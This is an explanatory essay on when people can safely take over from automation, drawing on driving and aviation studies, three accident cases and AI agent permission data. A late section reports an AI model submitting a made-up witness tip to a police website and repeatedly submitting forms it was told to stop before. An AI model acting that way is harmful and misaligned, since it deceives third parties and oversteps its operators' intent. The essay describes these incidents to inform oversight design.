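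A 2014 experiment suggests that manual flying skills fade more slowly than the skills needed to understand a situation. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Somebody who passes a test of manual control may therefore still be slow to work out what has gone wrong.

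### Making takeovers safer

Good evidence supports earlier warnings. In the test-track experiment, drivers who received the request 18 seconds before the obstacle started watching the road continuously with almost 9 seconds left, compared with about 3 seconds for drivers who received it 9 seconds before. The late group's sharpest swerves were about 1.6 times as hard as the early group's. But a machine can warn early only about problems it can foresee, such as an approaching motorway exit shown on a map. A sensor may fail without notice.

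Practice helps too, at least in the short term. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, but this was usually in the same session or soon after the first, so it doesn't show how they would respond a year later. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally and train them in how automation can fail, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Simulators can include only faults that somebody has thought of, so their users should also practise general ways of diagnosing a problem.

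Keeping people active is hard. Making the real machine fail more often would give them practice, but Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting it. Asking them to check its decisions can simply add to their workload, as in one experiment Bainbridge cites, where operators made the decisions themselves anyway. The Volvo reminders kept drivers looking at the road but did not make them understand that they had to act. It is probably better to give people a real part of the work, such as the specialist's share of routine scans, even if the machine could do that part more cheaply.

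The most reliable remedy is a design that never needs an urgent takeover. Victor and colleagues recommend that a car either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Bainbridge sorted industrial processes by how fast they can fail. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. If there is a little more time, operators can start with a few well-rehearsed actions that give them time to think. If the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, they can take over by hand.

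### When a takeover is a sound arrangement

A designer can rely on a person to take over if the machine detects its own limits and can then keep operating, or hold a safe state, for longer than a realistically slow person needs, including the time to understand the situation and regain stable control. The people who take over need recent practice, and the system has to stay safe if nobody responds.

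In the imaging department, handing the screening scans back to specialists meets these conditions as long as somebody notices when the program fails. A one-day failure leaves 200 scans, which take almost 17 hours to read, or a little over an hour a day over the 14 days available. If the department uses a program to read scans for suspected strokes and it fails at night, the specialist at home would still be too slow. The department needs a second way to read those scans in time, such as an agreement with a hospital that has a specialist on duty all night.

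## Recognising a failed division and revising it

A division of work that passes its tests can still fail years later because the machine, the staff or the cases have changed. Three accidents, in electricity supply, air defence and share trading, show different ways it can fail. For each one, it helps to ask which tasks the people and the machines did, how much time the people had, and what earlier sign they could have acted on.

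### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. An expert panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

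Lightly loaded power lines push voltage up. Grid operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing any work. Generators can also absorb reactive power. In Spain, people switched the reactors by hand, while automatic protection disconnected generators when the voltage rose too high. The disconnected generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

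The voltage on Spain's grid began to climb at 12:32:00. Fifty-seven seconds later, a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Other plants had already reduced their output or disconnected, so Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds, according to the trade magazine POWER.

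When the voltage began to climb, operators had about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity connected. They had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when the voltage was briefly too low. An operator who needed a minute to notice the rise, choose a reactor and connect it would have finished after the first disconnection.

There had been earlier signs. The voltage had varied more than usual since the morning, and power had swung back and forth across the grid twice in the half-hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage.

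Slow switching was only one of the causes. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Several large conventional generators did less to control voltage than expected under the rules. Some plants' protection systems disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without a delay to let a brief spike pass. Spain also let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, the same level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, so faster switching might have helped, but the panel did not single out slow switching as the cause.

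Spain and Portugal also had an automatic system that disconnects customers when generation runs short. It worked as designed but could not stop a collapse that started with high voltage, because the grid relied on people to handle that kind of emergency, and they responded more slowly.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

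On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both people on board. The computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) puts the crew's decision time at about one minute. Deciding faster would not have helped them. According to the same report, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

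The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The computer's criteria for this type of missile were very broad, because engineers had based them on weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq had.

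Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how commanders then tried to add a safeguard. They kept the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check before the system fired. Later, radar interference made the computer report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the computer was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as a launcher was available. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

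The crews were right to take real missiles seriously, but friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would raise about two false alarms alongside the nine true ones. This matches the record of US Patriot units, whose 11 engagements included two of friendly aircraft.

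Hawley had warned of the risks of using such automation in a 1992 paper, and the Army's own tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley explains that designers paid little attention to which functions the automation left to operators, or whether people could perform them. As the Army upgraded the system, control gradually passed from people to the computer, while training and procedures stayed much the same. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

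### Knight Capital

In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, the setting still activated the old program. That program was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them without retesting the program.

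When the market opened on 1 August, the old program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old program, starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

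At the open, senior staff saw a very large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting the software, so its technicians looked for the fault while the trades continued. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program there as well.

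Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Slow people, trusted machines and missing stops

| | Iberian blackout | Patriot shoot-downs | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of people | Connect the reactors | Question the classification and decide whether to fire | Notice wrong orders and stop them |
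| Function of machines | Disconnect generators at high voltage | Classify targets and, in automatic mode, fire | Send orders |
| Time for people to act | 57 seconds before the first large disconnection | About a minute in the Tornado case | 89 minutes before trading, then 45 minutes of mounting losses |
| Earlier sign | Unstable voltage and two power swings | Errors in tests and a written warning | 97 emails and a loss the year before |
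| Main failure of the division | People were too slow | People trusted a machine that was wrong | Nobody had a ready way to stop the machine |

One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine the same accident with more time. With ten more minutes, the Spanish operators could probably have connected the remaining reactors. Knight would have lost about another $100 million in that time, because its staff had no way to disconnect the software before they understood the fault. A longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado, but only because the computer would have corrected itself, since the crew could not have used the extra time well without other information.

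Each failure needs a different remedy. If people are too slow, the designer must automate the response or have them prepare it earlier, for example by keeping more reactors in reserve. If people trust a machine too much, they need independent information and practice with its mistakes. If people can't stop the machine, the designer should make the limits trigger an automatic cut-off and authorise somebody to disconnect the machine without first finding the cause. An accident may need more than one remedy, as in Spain, where the automatic protection also needed correcting.

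In all three accidents, attempted fixes also made matters worse. The Spanish and French operators stopped the power swings but raised the voltage, the Patriot commanders added a standby setting that the tactical director misunderstood, and Knight's technicians spread the fault to seven more servers. A designer should test a revision as carefully as the original arrangement, including how it interacts with everything left unchanged.

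A revision can also replace one failure with another. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger of trusting the machine, but it gave the decision to people who might be too slow. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get permission.

### Five checks on a working system

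Serious accidents are too rare to show in time whether a division of work still works well. Managers need measurements that change before accidents happen, and they should decide in advance which readings they will act on.

| Check | Reading that should trigger a change | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the available time people use | The number of cases that use more than 80% of it doubles | Find the step that has slowed down |
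| Share of requests answered late | More late answers than chance would explain | Choose one of the arrangements for people who are too slow |
| How often people override the machine, and how often they are right | Fewer than half of the overrides are right, or people miss most of the machine's errors | Give people better information, or take the override away |
| Results of drills | People catch fewer planted errors than the design assumes | Stop relying on them to catch the rest |
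| Performance when many events coincide | Any urgent case waits longer than it can | Limit the number of cases or add capacity |

Tracking how long people take to respond gives an earlier warning than counting late answers. Suppose an imaging department handles 90 suspected strokes a month, with 20 minutes available for each. The median response time is 10 minutes, and the natural logarithm of response time has a standard deviation of 0.3. About five responses a month take more than 16 minutes, including one that is late. If the median rises to 12 minutes, about 15 take more than 16 minutes, including four that are late. Ten extra responses over 16 minutes are much easier to notice than three extra late answers.

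The department first has to decide how many late answers it can tolerate. If it accepts 1 per cent, it should expect about one a month. At that rate, four or more would happen by chance in only about one month in 77, so four should trigger a change. The department should still investigate each late stroke result. It should count unanswered requests as late, and count urgent cases separately so that the many scans that can wait don't hide them.

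A low override rate can mean either that the machine is good or that people have stopped checking it. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and specialists override it ten times but are right only four times. They correct four errors but add six, for a net increase of two, and miss the program's other 46. To find the missed errors, the department needs later outcomes or a second reading of randomly chosen cases, including ones where the specialist and the program agreed.

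Drills are useful only if they include something unexpected, because a good score in a familiar drill mainly shows that people remember it. An Army inquiry criticised the training of Patriot crews for relying on "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board wanted exercises with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added cases like the 2003 shoot-downs to its training, but in 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

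The pass mark for a drill should be the success rate the design needs to be safe. If a veto is safe only when supervisors stop 80 per cent of wrong actions, and they stop nine out of 20 in a drill, the shortfall is too large to be bad luck. The designer should then change the arrangement, because telling the supervisors to concentrate harder is unlikely to close the gap.

Testing one event at a time can miss the worst case, as the backlog at Waymo showed. The department could simulate two stroke patients arriving together while its program is out of service, and time how long the second patient waits. It should also check that its displays and alarms stay accurate, since Knight's monitoring tool became inaccurate just when the staff needed it. Managers can choose which events to combine by looking for a common cause, such as a power cut that affects the scanner, the network and the telephone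 at once.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

In 2026 companies could apply these checks to AI agents, which may ask a person for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and called the reason "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

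A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, so they examined some of its proposals. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which is a bad sign in any system that relies on people to check.

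Anthropic therefore ran something close to a drill. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while Anthropic's own automatic check caught 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

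The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed. If they had reviewed every command alongside the check, and performed just as well as before, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The test therefore gives little support for having a person review every request as a backup.

Anthropic sells the product, and people may be more careful with their own code than with a test project. However, the company found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

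In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that the check might be worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

These people had too many requests to give each one much thought. A longer time limit would not help, because the agent already waits for an answer. A better division would have people judge the agent's plan and a few irreversible actions, and leave routine commands to the automatic check. Anthropic partly adopted this division in August, when it made the check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Taking over from the agent is safer than taking over a moving car,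 because nothing happens until the user replies.

### A false tip to the police

Another Anthropic model contacted the police without needing anyone's approval. On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a public tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

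The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model followed their wording but went against their purpose, since no one at Anthropic wanted it to send false evidence to the police.

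The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain why, so nobody can assume that the filter would let the next real tip through.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in a report that also covered other unintended actions on real websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

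When an agent acts without approval, its managers need a sixth measurement, which is how long it takes somebody to notice a wrong action. This false form took 72 days to discover. With the same delay, an agent that sent one false form a day would send 72 before anyone found out. A company could have staff read a random sample of the agent's actions every day and suspend the agent if they found even one serious action that its limits should have prevented.

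Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added a further check to future ones. It later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is a better remedy than a longer list of forbidden actions because it also covers actions nobody has thought of. In another case from the same report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Unlike an instruction to stop, a blocked connection works even if the agent doesn't recognise the last moment to stop.

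### When to repeat the comparison

A comparison between people and a machine applies only to the version of the machine tested. Anthropic's article on its automatic check also compared Claude Code with an OpenAI agent, using the versions available on 17 July. By the time the article appeared three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version, and Anthropic added a note that this could change the results.

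A new model version should therefore trigger at least a short test, and so should a change in the model's instructions, its tools, the confidence score at which it passes cases on, or the kind of cases it receives. Changes that seem too small to test can add up, as they did with Patriot over 25 years, and even one can matter, as when Knight moved one counter.

The short test should compare the versions case by case. Suppose the imaging department keeps 1,000 old scans with known outcomes, and the old and new programs each read 950 of them correctly. Their averages are identical, but the new program may have misread 30 scans that the old one read correctly. If it reports high confidence on those 30, the department's routing rule will no longer send them to a specialist. Some programs also give different answers when run twice on the same case, so the department should first run the old version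 twice to see how much disagreement is normal.

The department should repeat the full comparison with its specialists if the program's two versions disagree much more often than that, or if the new one has less reliable confidence scores or takes longer to answer. A program that is more accurate but takes 15 minutes instead of 2 may be useless for suspected strokes. The department should also repeat the comparison if the new version is much better, because specialists who used to correct the program's errors may now mostly overrule its right answers.

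Until the results are in, the new version can read scans without anyone acting on its answers. The department should also keep the old version and practise switching back to it. Knight's technicians tried to return to their earlier software during the emergency, and only then discovered that it wasn't safe.

### Blame for people who had no time

After an accident, investigators often concentrate on the last person who could have prevented it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this person's position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times, Elish argues that a person in an automated system may likewise absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails.

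The F/A-18 case fits this description. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and the board's reasoning hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience that could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

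In its order fining Knight $12 million, the SEC (2013) concentrated on the firm's missing controls rather than on the technician who overlooked a server. It said that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the accident. The panel on the Iberian blackout left national authorities to determine liability. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*).

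Blaming the wrong person is unjust and makes it harder to revise the division of work. A reprimand leaves the next operator with the same alarms, controls and time to respond, though it may satisfy the public.

People can still deserve blame if they had the time, the information and the means to act. Investigators can test this by putting several trained people through the same event in a simulator without telling them what is coming. If most stop the machine in time, the original operator may have been careless, but if most fail too, investigators should question the people who designed and approved the arrangement. For example, a hospital could discipline a specialist who took 25 minutes to read a stroke scan from home when only 20 were available, but the next specialist on call would also need 25 minutes.
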